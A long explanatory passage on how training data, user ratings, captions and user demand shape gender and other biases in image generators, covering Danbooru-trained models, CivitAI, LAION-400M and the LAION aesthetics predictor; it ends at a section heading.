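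Not every later model takes its quality words from votes. Park and colleagues added further aesthetic labels to later versions of Illustrious but did not publish how they assigned them. *oboro* (2025) presents a generator for anime studios, trained on pictures whose rights the developers had checked. Its quality labels come from an automatic aesthetic predictor that scores each picture from 1 to 10. About the top 3% are labeled "excellent score". That label depends on whoever supplied the predictor's training ratings, and not directly on Danbooru's voters.

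### Is it a male audience's taste?

According to Fanlore, Danbooru "appears to primarily cater to heterosexual men". Fanlore bases this claim on the site's tagging rules and voting habits and cites no survey or traffic figures. If the claim is right and the votes shape the output, people who use these models get pictures that suit a male audience.

One of its examples is that Danbooru has a "male focus" tag, while the site's editors deleted the matching "female focus" tag. This shows that the editors treat pictures of men as the exception, which they are on the site. A search tag is more useful for a small group of pictures than for most of the archive, so the "male focus" tag would make sense whoever was searching.

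The pictures are weak evidence about the audience. About 300,000 posts have a tag for romance or sex between female characters, a theme that appeals to both men and women. Women also draw female characters. Noizi Ito, whom the tag guide lists as a woman, illustrated the *Haruhi Suzumiya* novels, and her name is on 1,487 posts. Women are also a sizeable minority of *Jump*'s readers, so they presumably drew some of the fan art of its heroines.

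Even a good survey of Danbooru's visitors would be incomplete, because the people who visit are not necessarily the people who vote. Voters matter for the "masterpiece" label, while uploaders and approvers matter for what is in the archive at all. A survey would need separate questions about each role.

The available evidence indicates that models trained on Danbooru learn from a collection that mostly depicts women, and that some of them learn to treat its voters' favourites as the best pictures. Those voters are plausibly mostly heterosexual men, but Fanlore's article does not establish this. Even if a survey found that 85% of the voters were men, it would not show that the models inherit specifically male taste, because the women who vote might favour much the same pictures. To show that, someone would need to compare the votes of men and women on the same pictures.

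### Archives with other audiences

Danbooru's software is free to copy, and fans of other subjects have built similar archives. e621 opened in 2007 and collects art of human-like animals, much of it pornographic. It had more than 5 million images in August 2026. Derpibooru opened in 2012 and collects fan art of *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. It had about 3.4 million images in the same month.

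The intended audience of *My Little Pony* is a particularly bad guide to who made and chose the pictures. The toy company Hasbro aimed the series mainly at young girls, but it also attracted a large following of adults, many of them men, who drew much of the art and built the archives. Derpibooru's users post suggestive, explicit and gruesome pictures, so the site has separate ratings for them. An analyst who knew only that a model had trained on *My Little Pony* pictures might wrongly expect something suitable for small children.

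Pony Diffusion is a series of image generators that began with this material. According to its developer, the sixth version was trained on roughly equal amounts of pony, furry, cartoon and anime pictures. It also has quality words, such as "score_9", which are based on the developer's own ranking of the pictures by personal preference. Typing "score_9" therefore steers the output toward the developer's taste, rather than toward what a site's users voted for, as "masterpiece" does in Illustrious.

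Comparing these models isn't enough to tell how much an archive's audience matters. If Pony Diffusion produced more images of men than Illustrious did, the archives' audiences could be the reason, but so could the choice of series, the share of animal characters, the developer's ranking or the captions.

Gelbooru allows a cleaner comparison because it imports Danbooru's posts automatically, so the two sites have millions of pictures in common but separate groups of voters. A researcher could rank the shared pictures by each site's scores and compare the share of men in the two top bands. Since the drawings are the same, any difference would have to come from the voters or from how each site displays the pictures.

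Derpibooru's history also suggests that votes can be an unreliable measure of quality. During the George Floyd protests in 2020, its users heavily downvoted fan art that supported Black Lives Matter. A developer who labelled pictures by score would have marked some of these "worst quality" because of their politics, and the model would have had no way to distinguish those labels from ones given for bad drawing.

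## CivitAI: models adapted by their users

CivitAI (also written Civitai) is a website where hobbyists share image generators and the pictures they make with them. It opened in 2022. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month in November 2024.

The pictures posted on CivitAI show far more women than men, and most are rated above "safe". Danbooru is an obvious possible source of this skew, because models trained on it are popular on the site. But CivitAI's users also train models, write prompts, and choose what to post and download, so it is hard to tell how much of the skew comes from training data and how much from what the users want.

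### Adapters

A complete image generator, such as Illustrious or Pony Diffusion, is called a checkpoint. Most files on CivitAI are adapters, small add-ons that change what a checkpoint draws and can't produce pictures on their own. An adapter might teach a checkpoint one character, a style of ink drawing or a type of hat. By January 2025 the site had 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic's study of the platform.

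The most common type of adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A generator stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of these numbers, whereas a LoRA leaves them alone and adds a correction:

adapted weights = W + B × A

W is one of the original tables, B is a tall, narrow table, and A is a short, wide one. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 16,000 numbers in total, and training adjusts only those. The resulting file is small, and a hobbyist can train it on relatively few pictures. Wagner and Cetinic reproduce the training record of one adapter trained on 108 pictures.

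The person who trains an adapter picks its training pictures and usually doesn't publish them. Cleaning up the data behind a base model (the checkpoint a hobbyist starts from) therefore does little to control what adapters add later.

### Forty million posted pictures

Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 40.6 million images posted to CivitAI between November 2022 and December 2024, and of about 231,000 models. The site gives each image one of five ratings, from PG, its "safe" level, to XXX. The share of images rated above PG rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of the increase came in the first half of 2024, and after June the share stayed close to 80%.

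The 80% includes images rated PG-13, the next level above PG, which covers revealing clothes, violence and light gore, so these images were not necessarily all pornographic. The number of PG images also grew, from about 16,000 a month to 1.1 million, because the whole site was growing quickly.

Wagner and Cetinic ran a 0.1% sample of the images, 40,636 in all, through MiVOLO, a program that estimates age and gender from appearance. It detected 29,073 figures, with an average of 6.24 female figures for each male one. The mean estimated age was 23.7 for the female figures and 31.2 for the male ones. The female figures' estimated ages also varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.1 years, compared with 9.1 for the male figures.

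The average ratio of 6.24 weights all 24 months equally, so January 2023, with 26 sampled images, counts as much as December 2024, with 5,139. Weighting each month by its number of figures changes the average only slightly, to about 6.0.

The monthly data also show that the growth of adult content did not cause the gender gap. During 2024 the share of images rated above PG rose from 59% to 80%, while the ratio of female to male figures stayed between 5.2 and 6.8, with no clear trend. Female figures also outnumbered male ones in PG images, by about 3.3 to 1 in December 2024. This ratio is calculated from that month's overall ratio of 5.8 to 1 and the shares of female and male figures that appeared in PG images, which were 14.0% and 24.9%.

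Both the ratings and the gender labels contain errors. CivitAI rates images using automatic classifiers and manual review, and Wagner and Cetinic point out that such classifiers wrongly flag women as explicit more often than men. This could partly explain why they found that 85% of pictures of women were rated above PG, compared with 74% of pictures of men. It would also move some harmless pictures of women out of the PG group, making the figure of 3.3 too low.

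MiVOLO has trouble with stylised figures, and many pictures on CivitAI mix cartoon and photographic features. MiVOLO also recognises only two genders, and Wagner and Cetinic warn that it may make more mistakes with darker-skinned people and misjudge the ages of older women. Invented characters often have no true age, so the two averages describe how old the figures look. But the gender gap is too large for ordinary errors to explain. If the real split were even, MiVOLO would have had to mistake about 70% of the men for women, and no women for men.

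### Testing the models without their users

A picture appears on CivitAI because someone chose a model, typed a prompt and liked the result enough to post it. The gender ratio in the posted pictures reflects all of these choices. Suppose users ask for women four times as often as for men, and post 60% of the pictures of women but only 40% of the pictures of men. Pictures of women will then outnumber pictures of men six to one on the site, even if the model treats both alike.

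To remove the influence of users' prompts, Wagner and Cetinic also gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints two one-word prompts, "woman" and "man", with the same settings and the same random starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The same prompts produced less biased pictures, though still biased ones, in two versions of Stable Diffusion, from which most of the ten checkpoints descend.

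This shows the models' own bias better than the posted images do, because nobody asked for nudity or a suit and nobody threw away the results they disliked. The general web images used to train Stable Diffusion may explain its milder bias, but the stronger bias of the adapted models has to come from what people did to the base model afterwards, such as training it further on new pictures and captions.

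The test was small, with one picture per prompt from each of twelve models. With different starting noise, some of the women might have been clothed and some of the men unclothed. A few hundred pictures per model would show how often each happens.

The test also can't explain why there are six women for every man, since the prompts named the gender. It measures the association between women and nudity. Measuring how often the models draw women would require a prompt such as "a person reading". The test doesn't entirely remove the users' influence either, because their downloads determined which ten checkpoints were tested. If people prefer models that draw nude women by default, a random selection of checkpoints would show less of this than the top ten.

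### Danbooru's tags on photographs

Anyone who trains an adapter needs a caption for each picture. Writing captions by hand is slow, so most people use a program. CLIP Interrogator uses CLIP to compare a picture with a fixed vocabulary of artists, mediums and art movements, and produces a description in sentences. The alternative is a tagger trained on Danbooru, which produces a list such as "1girl, red dress, white background". Popular training programs include these taggers or offer them as an extension.

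Wagner and Cetinic searched the 40,000 most downloaded models for traces of their training captions, which some training programs save in the model file. They could identify the captioning system for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator. Among models that depict real people, 42.6% had Danbooru tags.

Adapters that depict real people are normally trained on photographs, but Danbooru's volunteers created their tags for finding anime drawings. Many of the tags describe sexual content, and comparatively few cover subjects such as nature or art history. An automatic tagger applies the same tags to any image, so a photograph of a sixty-year-old actress at a press conference may well be tagged "1girl".

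The 70% could be too high for CivitAI as a whole. Wagner and Cetinic could not identify captions for nearly three quarters of the 40,000 models, and the programs that save captions may be the same ones that come with a Danbooru tagger. The method also detects Danbooru's vocabulary rather than the use of a tagger, so it would count someone who typed the tags by hand.

About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category. A model counts if it has a single such tag, so the figure doesn't show how explicit the training pictures were.

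The tags could affect the images a model produces. Tagging a photograph "1girl" in an adapter's training captions connects it with everything the checkpoint already associates with that tag. In a checkpoint trained on Danbooru, those associations come mostly from drawings of young-looking women. This could plausibly carry one community's habits into pictures of people who have nothing to do with anime, but Wagner and Cetinic did not test it. Testing it would require training two adapters on the same photographs, one captioned with tags and one with sentences, and comparing the images they produce.

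Captions are a weaker explanation for the number of women. A tagger describes pictures that somebody has already chosen, so the tagger's vocabulary doesn't change how many of them show women.

Danbooru's vocabulary also helps to block abusive images. Haidra, an organisation that provides decentralised computing power for image generation, uses a tagger trained on Danbooru to recognise and block them.

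### What users ask for

The best evidence of demand comes from CivitAI's "bounties", requests that users post before a model has generated anything. Users offer the site's currency to whoever makes what they want. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA. Adult content made up 48% of all requests, and more than half of each week's requests by September 2024. These figures don't count PG-13 content as adult, whereas the 80% figure for posted images does.

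Of the 323 identified requests for pictures or models of real people, 289 were for women and 31 for men, a ratio of about nine to one, which is higher than in the posted images. Requesters choose whom to name without influence from a base model's data or a tagger, so users' wishes can clearly produce a large gender gap by themselves. However, these were only 7% of all requests, and the gap may be smaller for invented characters.

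Bounties are an imperfect measure of what users in general want. People pay for things they can't easily make, so someone whose favourite model already draws what they like has no reason to post a bounty. Bounties also overrepresent the most active 20% of requesters, who posted about half of them.

The supply of some kinds of model is even more uneven. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found more than 34,000 models tagged "celebrity", from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had uploaded 975. A count of models therefore depends heavily on the interests of a few prolific uploaders. The almost 15 million downloads of these models are better evidence that many other people wanted them.

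Uploaders' own tags are harder to interpret because they are also advertising. Wagner and Cetinic suspect a feedback loop in which uploaders add popular tags so that more people find their models, which makes those tags more popular still. They found that 29% of all models had the tag "woman", and 21% of those also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man". Not all popular adapters are about women, and ten of the 30 most downloaded exist to steer a model away from faults such as badly drawn hands.

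CivitAI's users are also unlikely to be typical of people who use image generators. *Civiverse* (Palmini, Wagner and Cetinić, 2024), a study of prompts from the site, notes that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules against sexual content. People who want it have to go elsewhere, and CivitAI was the largest site that let them make it, so some of the demand there results from other companies' rules. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Wagner and Cetinić measured the users' gender, so their results show what users of this site ask for and post, which is not necessarily what men want.

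User demand seems to better explain how many women appear, but how they look when the prompt gives no details probably has more to do with the popular checkpoints. The two are connected because users built those checkpoints and made them popular.

### Changes since 2024

Wagner and Cetinic's data end in December 2024, and in May 2025 CivitAI banned all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) attributed the ban to demands from payment companies and to new laws, including the Take It Down Act in the United States. About 15% of the adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data were of real people and so fell under the ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing models.

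Two months later, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. CivitAI responded by removing the company's core models from its own online generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

According to Civitai (2025), payment companies also demanded in January 2025 that the site remove all adult content. The company reports that after the site lost ordinary card payments, the number of people buying its currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the site stopped letting users spend free credits on adult images. In April 2026 it split into civitai.com for safe content and civitai.red for adult content (TechTactician, *6 Sites Like Civitai*).

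In November 2026, CivitAI's training tool could still automatically label a whole set of pictures with either tags or captions, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements. By default, the tool now leaves out some unhelpful tags, such as "lowres" and "official art". Both are Danbooru tags, which suggests that the tool still uses that vocabulary.

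The split also allows a new comparison. The same model, with the same files, can be listed on both sites, but civitai.com checks its listings for mature content. Comparing samples of pictures made with the same models and posted to each site would show how much of the gender gap remains when adult content is excluded.

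## LAION-400M: gender in web images and in the models trained on them

Many of CivitAI's checkpoints are versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists adapted. Stable Diffusion itself learned from ordinary web images supplied by LAION, a non-profit organisation that turns web scrapes into public datasets. LAION-400M, released in 2021, is the dataset in which researchers have counted people most thoroughly. Its pictures have no common audience, because they come from shops, blogs, newspapers and many other kinds of site. But researchers can measure who appears in them, and whether models trained on such pictures reproduce the same pattern.

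### From web page to training pair

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. Most researchers who wanted to build similar models used LAION's public datasets instead, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they built the dataset. They searched Common Crawl for images with alt text and downloaded them. They dropped duplicates and any image-text pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Then they used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained.

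LAION published links to the images instead of the images themselves, so the dataset shrinks as websites delete pictures. Girrbach and colleagues could still download 90.7% of it in September 2022.

A larger successor, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion pairs. Its builders followed nearly the same steps but lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for other languages (*LAION-5B*, 2022). The early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

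The available counts of source websites are for LAION-5B. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* reports nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest, where users collect pictures they like; 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops; and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations. Together these three supply only about 6% of the pairs. Sources are more concentrated in a subset of 12 million images with high automatic aesthetic scores. According to 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI*, almost half of those came from 100 sites, including Pinterest, blogs, photo-sharing sites and shops.

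Many captions therefore come from people who are selling something. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out that website owners often write alt text to rank higher in search engines. They also found that "black" and "white" in such captions overwhelmingly describe clothes, not people. Only about 29% of the LAION-400M images that Girrbach and colleagues downloaded showed a person large enough to label.

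The CLIP filter can also change who appears. Hong and colleagues tested it on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a similar web scrape, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. In a sample of about 11,000 images with exactly one detected face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%. Among people who looked younger than 20, however, female faces passed the filter more often than male ones.

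Stock-photo sites and American and British news sites also passed at high rates, perhaps because they describe their pictures literally. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether CLIP itself favoured pictures of men or whether those pictures came more often from sites with good alt text. LAION used the same kind of filter, which may have raised the share of men in LAION-400M too. Checking this would require the pairs that LAION discarded.

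### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues labelled people in LAION-400M. They used an object detector to draw 276.8 million boxes around apparent people, then discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels didn't reliably match human ones in smaller boxes. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

Three large models that can interpret images sorted 3 million of the boxes by gender into "male", "female", "mixed" (several people of different genders) and "unclear". A smaller classifier, trained on 25,000 boxes for each label, then labelled the whole dataset. The three models had agreed on the label for nearly all of these training boxes.

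The classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-out test boxes. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the test set contained only boxes on which several models agreed, and these are easier than average. On two other datasets, it matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time.

They trained a second classifier for perceived race or ethnicity in much the same way, but chose candidate pictures by searching the alt text for country names and ethnic terms. The three large models confirmed the suggested category for 33.5% of the "Black" candidates and only 2.7% of the "Latino" ones.

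Two people then checked 648 images. They never chose "man" where the classifier had chosen "woman", or the reverse. The disagreements were about which boxes were "unclear" or "mixed", and the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the person was barely visible. For race, agreement between the people and the classifier was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people's agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.65, so the categories themselves account for much of the uncertainty.

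About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. An earlier study with human labels, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), found a larger gap. The researchers paid workers to label people in Google Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with alt text. Three workers judged each person, and in the training images all three agreed on gender 92.5% of the time.

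| | LAION-400M | Google Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged gender | Classifier | Three workers per person |
| Boxes labelled | 199.9 million | 35,347 |
| Men | 42% | 63.6% |
| Women | 35% | 35.1% |
| Unclear, mixed or disputed | 23% | 1.3% |
| Men per woman | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The share of women is almost the same in both columns, but the share of men differs. Men in LAION-400M's unclear or mixed boxes can't fully explain this difference. Every such box would have to show a man for the shares to nearly match, and some show several people or nobody. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, because Girrbach and colleagues got results close to those for LAION-400M when they ran their classifiers on Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset from a similar source. Garcia and colleagues kept only fairly large, clear photographs of single people, and men may be more common in those.

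Garcia and colleagues also found that 43% of the women were posing, compared with 21% of the men, and that 5% of the women were playing sports, compared with 27% of the men.

### Crime words

Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt text for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist", "fraud" and "warrant". In the matching images, men appeared 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often than expected and people perceived as Black 51% more often, while people perceived as White appeared 22% less often.

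These percentages are relative to each group's usual share, so they are hard to compare between large and small groups. If men make up 52% of the images that show only one gender, an increase of 57% takes them to 82%, and an increase of more than 92% would be impossible. A group with a 2% share could rise by 206% and still make up about 6% of the images.

The words also don't show the person's role, but CLIP still learns from the image-text pairs that contain them. "Prosecution" could appear under a picture of a lawyer, "arrest" under one of a police officer and "battery" under one of a man holding a drill.

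The captions also differed in tone. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. Yet a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to the captions for women. Its developers had trained it to detect hatred of women and immigrants, and it gave many of its high scores to sexual content.

### Do the models follow the data?

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these imbalances carry over to models. They used lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the words that occur at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 from the larger list.

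For each word, they found the matching captions, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with CLIP's association score for the same word:

association = (average match with images of women − average match with images of men) / standard deviation of all the matches

A positive score means CLIP matches the word more closely with women. For Stable Diffusion, they used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, and generated pictures until they had 100 showing exactly one person of clear gender or had made 500 attempts. They then calculated the share of women.

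Finally, they plotted each word as a point, with its share of women in the data on one axis and the model's result on the other, and fitted a straight line. R² measures how well the line predicts the model's results:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

It is 1 if every point is on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average does. Here is an invented example with four words:

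| Word | Women in training images | Women in generated images | Line's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Chef | 40% | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Teacher | 60% | 30% | 50% | −20 |
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 70% | 10 |

The squared errors add up to 600. The share in the generated images averages 40%, and the squared distances from that average add up to 2,600. R² is therefore 1 − 600/2,600, or about 0.77.

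The model in this example draws women 40% of the time, although they appear in 50% of the training images. R² is high anyway, because it measures how well differences between words in the training images predict differences between the same words in the generated images. A model could draw too few women for every word and still get an R² of 1.

When Girrbach and colleagues used images from LAION-400M to measure CLIP's associations, R² was 0.71. With two other sets of images, it was 0.64 and 0.57. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The 60–70% mentioned earlier comes from these values.

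The other 30–40% of the variation between words is not necessarily bias that the models added. It may reflect indirect associations, such as the one between cockpits and men, or mismatched data, since Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B and the counts are from LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion also encodes prompts with a component from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

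Chance probably explains little of the remaining variance for Stable Diffusion. With 100 pictures per word, the measured share is typically off by about 5 points when the true share is 50%. If the words' shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, this noise accounts for only about 3% of their variance.

The prediction also works less well within narrow groups of words. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between bias in the data and bias in CLIP was positive but low. Nearly all the crime words lean towards men in both the data and the model, which leaves little variation for a linear fit to predict.

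Girrbach and colleagues also tried to examine race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who weren't White. If a word has 100 matching images and 2% show people perceived as Southeast Asian, the estimate for that group depends on two images. More than half of the boxes also had no clear race label.

Even for gender, the correlation doesn't prove that the gender balance in LAION-400M caused the models' bias. Most nurses are women, so most nurses pictured in LAION-400M, in OpenAI's undisclosed data and in most other large photo collections probably are too. A model trained on one collection would therefore tend to match counts from another. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with counts from a dataset that the models weren't trained on. If R² stayed near 0.64, the correlation would be weak evidence about the effect of LAION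 in particular. Retraining a model on a different mix of images would test cause more directly.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate the imbalance?

Because a high R² is compatible with too few women overall, researchers have also asked whether models amplify the bias in their data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in LAION's data and in two versions of Stable Diffusion. They measured amplification in percentage points:

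amplification = |women in generated images − 50| − |women in training images − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the pictures of engineers in the training data, but in only 10% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of women went from 25 to 40 points below an even split, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across occupations was 12.6 points.

Seshadri and colleagues argue that much of this comes from an unfair comparison. Their prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

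Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of which 200 show women, and its captions mention gender at those rates:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Caption states gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Caption does not state gender | 64 | 560 | 10% |

A prompt for "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions in the last row. A model that matched that row exactly would draw women 10% of the time. Compared with all the pictures, it would seem to amplify the bias by about 10 points, even though it had only copied its training data. A similar mechanism may explain why an anime model draws a woman when the prompt includes "doctor" but no gender tag.

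Seshadri and colleagues repeated their comparison with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.8 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.4 |

When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points, partly because most of those captions stated a gender and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. Amplification was still small, at 2.1 points, for captions that did not state a gender.

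Some amplification remained unexplained, especially for prompts beginning "A portrait photo of", where it was 8.7 points even with the most similar captions. Changing a prompt's wording could also reverse the gender balance. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

Their average also leaves out occupations that lean towards one gender in the data and the other in the output. Girrbach and colleagues found many words that appear mostly with women in LAION-400M but for which Stable Diffusion generates mostly men. The captions don't easily explain these cases, because if people mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, images captioned without gender words should lean even more towards women.

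Other researchers disagree about whether the model amplifies bias. Seshadri and colleagues cite work by Friedrich and colleagues, who found amplification after choosing training images by how well they matched the prompt, regardless of their captions. The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Someone who asks for a mechanic and gets a woman one time in ten sees fewer women than the training pictures contain, and the reason makes no difference to that person. It matters to a developer because, if the captions are the cause, stating gender in them as consistently for men as for women could help without adding any pictures.

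### Newer image generators

Researchers could trace these effects in early versions of Stable Diffusion because LAION's data were public. Most tests of newer generators can only measure the output. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) asked Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, Meta's Emu, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for pictures of people in 30 professions. Meta and OpenAI have not published details of the data used to train Emu and DALL-E 3.

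Both Stability AI models drew only men for "CEO" and "doctor" and only women for "nurse". Emu's CEOs were 98% male, and its nurses were 82% female. DALL-E 3 did almost the opposite, drawing more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. Women made up 78% of its CEOs and 82% of its surgeons.

Hammad and Sowah's results for DALL-E 3 mostly reflect how OpenAI's system rewrites prompts, so the model's training data are not a likely explanation for them. They found that the system rewrote every prompt before generating a picture, even when they asked it not to. In one case, it turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. The results therefore can't show whether the image model would draw men or women if it received the original words.

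Emu's output may also have depended on more than the prompt. When the researchers used a Pakistani phone number to ask it for a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. When they used a Ghanaian number, the pictures had Ghanaian flags.

Generated images can be skewed in other traits even when the prompts balance the genders. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model from the stock-image company Freepik. They used equal numbers of prompts for men, women and non-binary people, with positive, negative and neutral descriptions of appearance. Women and non-binary people who often use social media then rated 1,200 of the images.

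People with lighter skin appeared in 86.5% of the pictures, and the raters put 74% in a younger age group. The raters also found explicit content in 22%, although Freepik had trained F-Lite on images it considered safe for work. The prompts were about beauty, so requests for plumbers or politicians might produce older people. To explain the skew, researchers would also need access to the training images and captions, and to any human ratings the developers used afterwards.

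## The LAION aesthetics predictor: whose ratings chose the images

Human ratings influenced which images were used to train Stable Diffusion. For the first version, its developers used about 600 million LAION-5B images that scored at least 5 out of 10 on the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small program that imitates the ratings people once gave to pictures. Those people were mainly photographers in an online contest and fans of AI-generated art. Researchers also use the predictor to grade the pictures that generators produce.

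### From image to score

Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the predictor in 2022. CLIP first turns an image into a list of 768 numbers. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (w₇₆₈ × x₇₆₈) + b

The x values are CLIP's numbers for the image. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores come close to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked each image. The predictor doesn't use captions, and its score depends only on what CLIP's numbers capture. It also adds the effect of each feature separately, so if soft evening light adds half a point to a landscape, it adds about half a point to a photograph of a car crash.

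Other models made slightly smaller errors in predicting the ratings. As Schuhmann explained in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), he and his colleagues chose the simple one because they liked its ranking of LAION's images best. He then published subsets of the 2.37 billion images with English captions:

| Minimum score | Images | Share of images with English captions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
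| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

### Who gave the ratings

In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings to three datasets, partly through an unlisted video they found in LAION's chat forum.

| | Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
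| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Kind of image | Contest photographs, 2002–2012 | AI-generated pictures | Web images, chosen to teach the predictor about text in pictures |
| Raters | Users of dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |

The contest's voters gave about 54 million ratings, compared with roughly 215,000 in the other two datasets together. But training used one average score per image and counted every image once, so an enthusiast's single rating of a generated picture counted as much as the average of some 200 contest votes. The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings in their dataset, so they effectively decided the scores of about 30% of all the training images. Their influence may be even greater, because single votes vary more than averages and extreme scores affect the model's weights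 more.

Voting on the contest site was less concentrated. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Even if every review were a vote included in AVA, they would make up only about 14% of AVA's votes. Of the 41 reviewers who gave a location, 95% lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Buschek and Thorp describe the group as mostly middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities.

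John David Pressman collected the enthusiasts' ratings but did not survey the raters. He assumed that most lived in the United States and Europe, and warned that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, points out that anyone can use such rating sites, but mainly people who already like synthetic images know where to vote. Taylor and colleagues give no figures for the raters' gender in any of the three datasets.

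### Contest scores without the contest

Each contest on dpchallenge.com has a theme, such as skyscapes, and voters judge how good a photograph is for that theme, so scores are comparable only within a contest. The AVA paper found that photographs in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores.

Suppose two photographs each have an average score of 6.0. One was entered in a skyscape contest where the average was 6.2, so voters rated it slightly below the typical entry. The other was entered in a contest about fear where the average was 5.2, so it was one of the better entries. The predictor learned from both scores without the contest themes. Across many contests, it learns to score pleasant subjects higher, even if voters admired the best frightening photographs just as much.

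Subtracting each contest's average would give −0.2 and +0.8 and remove this effect. It would also erase any real difference in quality between contests, for instance if skyscapes attracted more skilled photographers. The other two datasets don't have this problem because their raters judged each image on its own, but training treated the two kinds of score as equivalent.

Averaging also hid disagreement. A picture that half the voters rated 9 and half rated 3 had the same score in the predictor's training data as one that everybody rated 6. AVA's compilers found that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional.

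### Which captions pass

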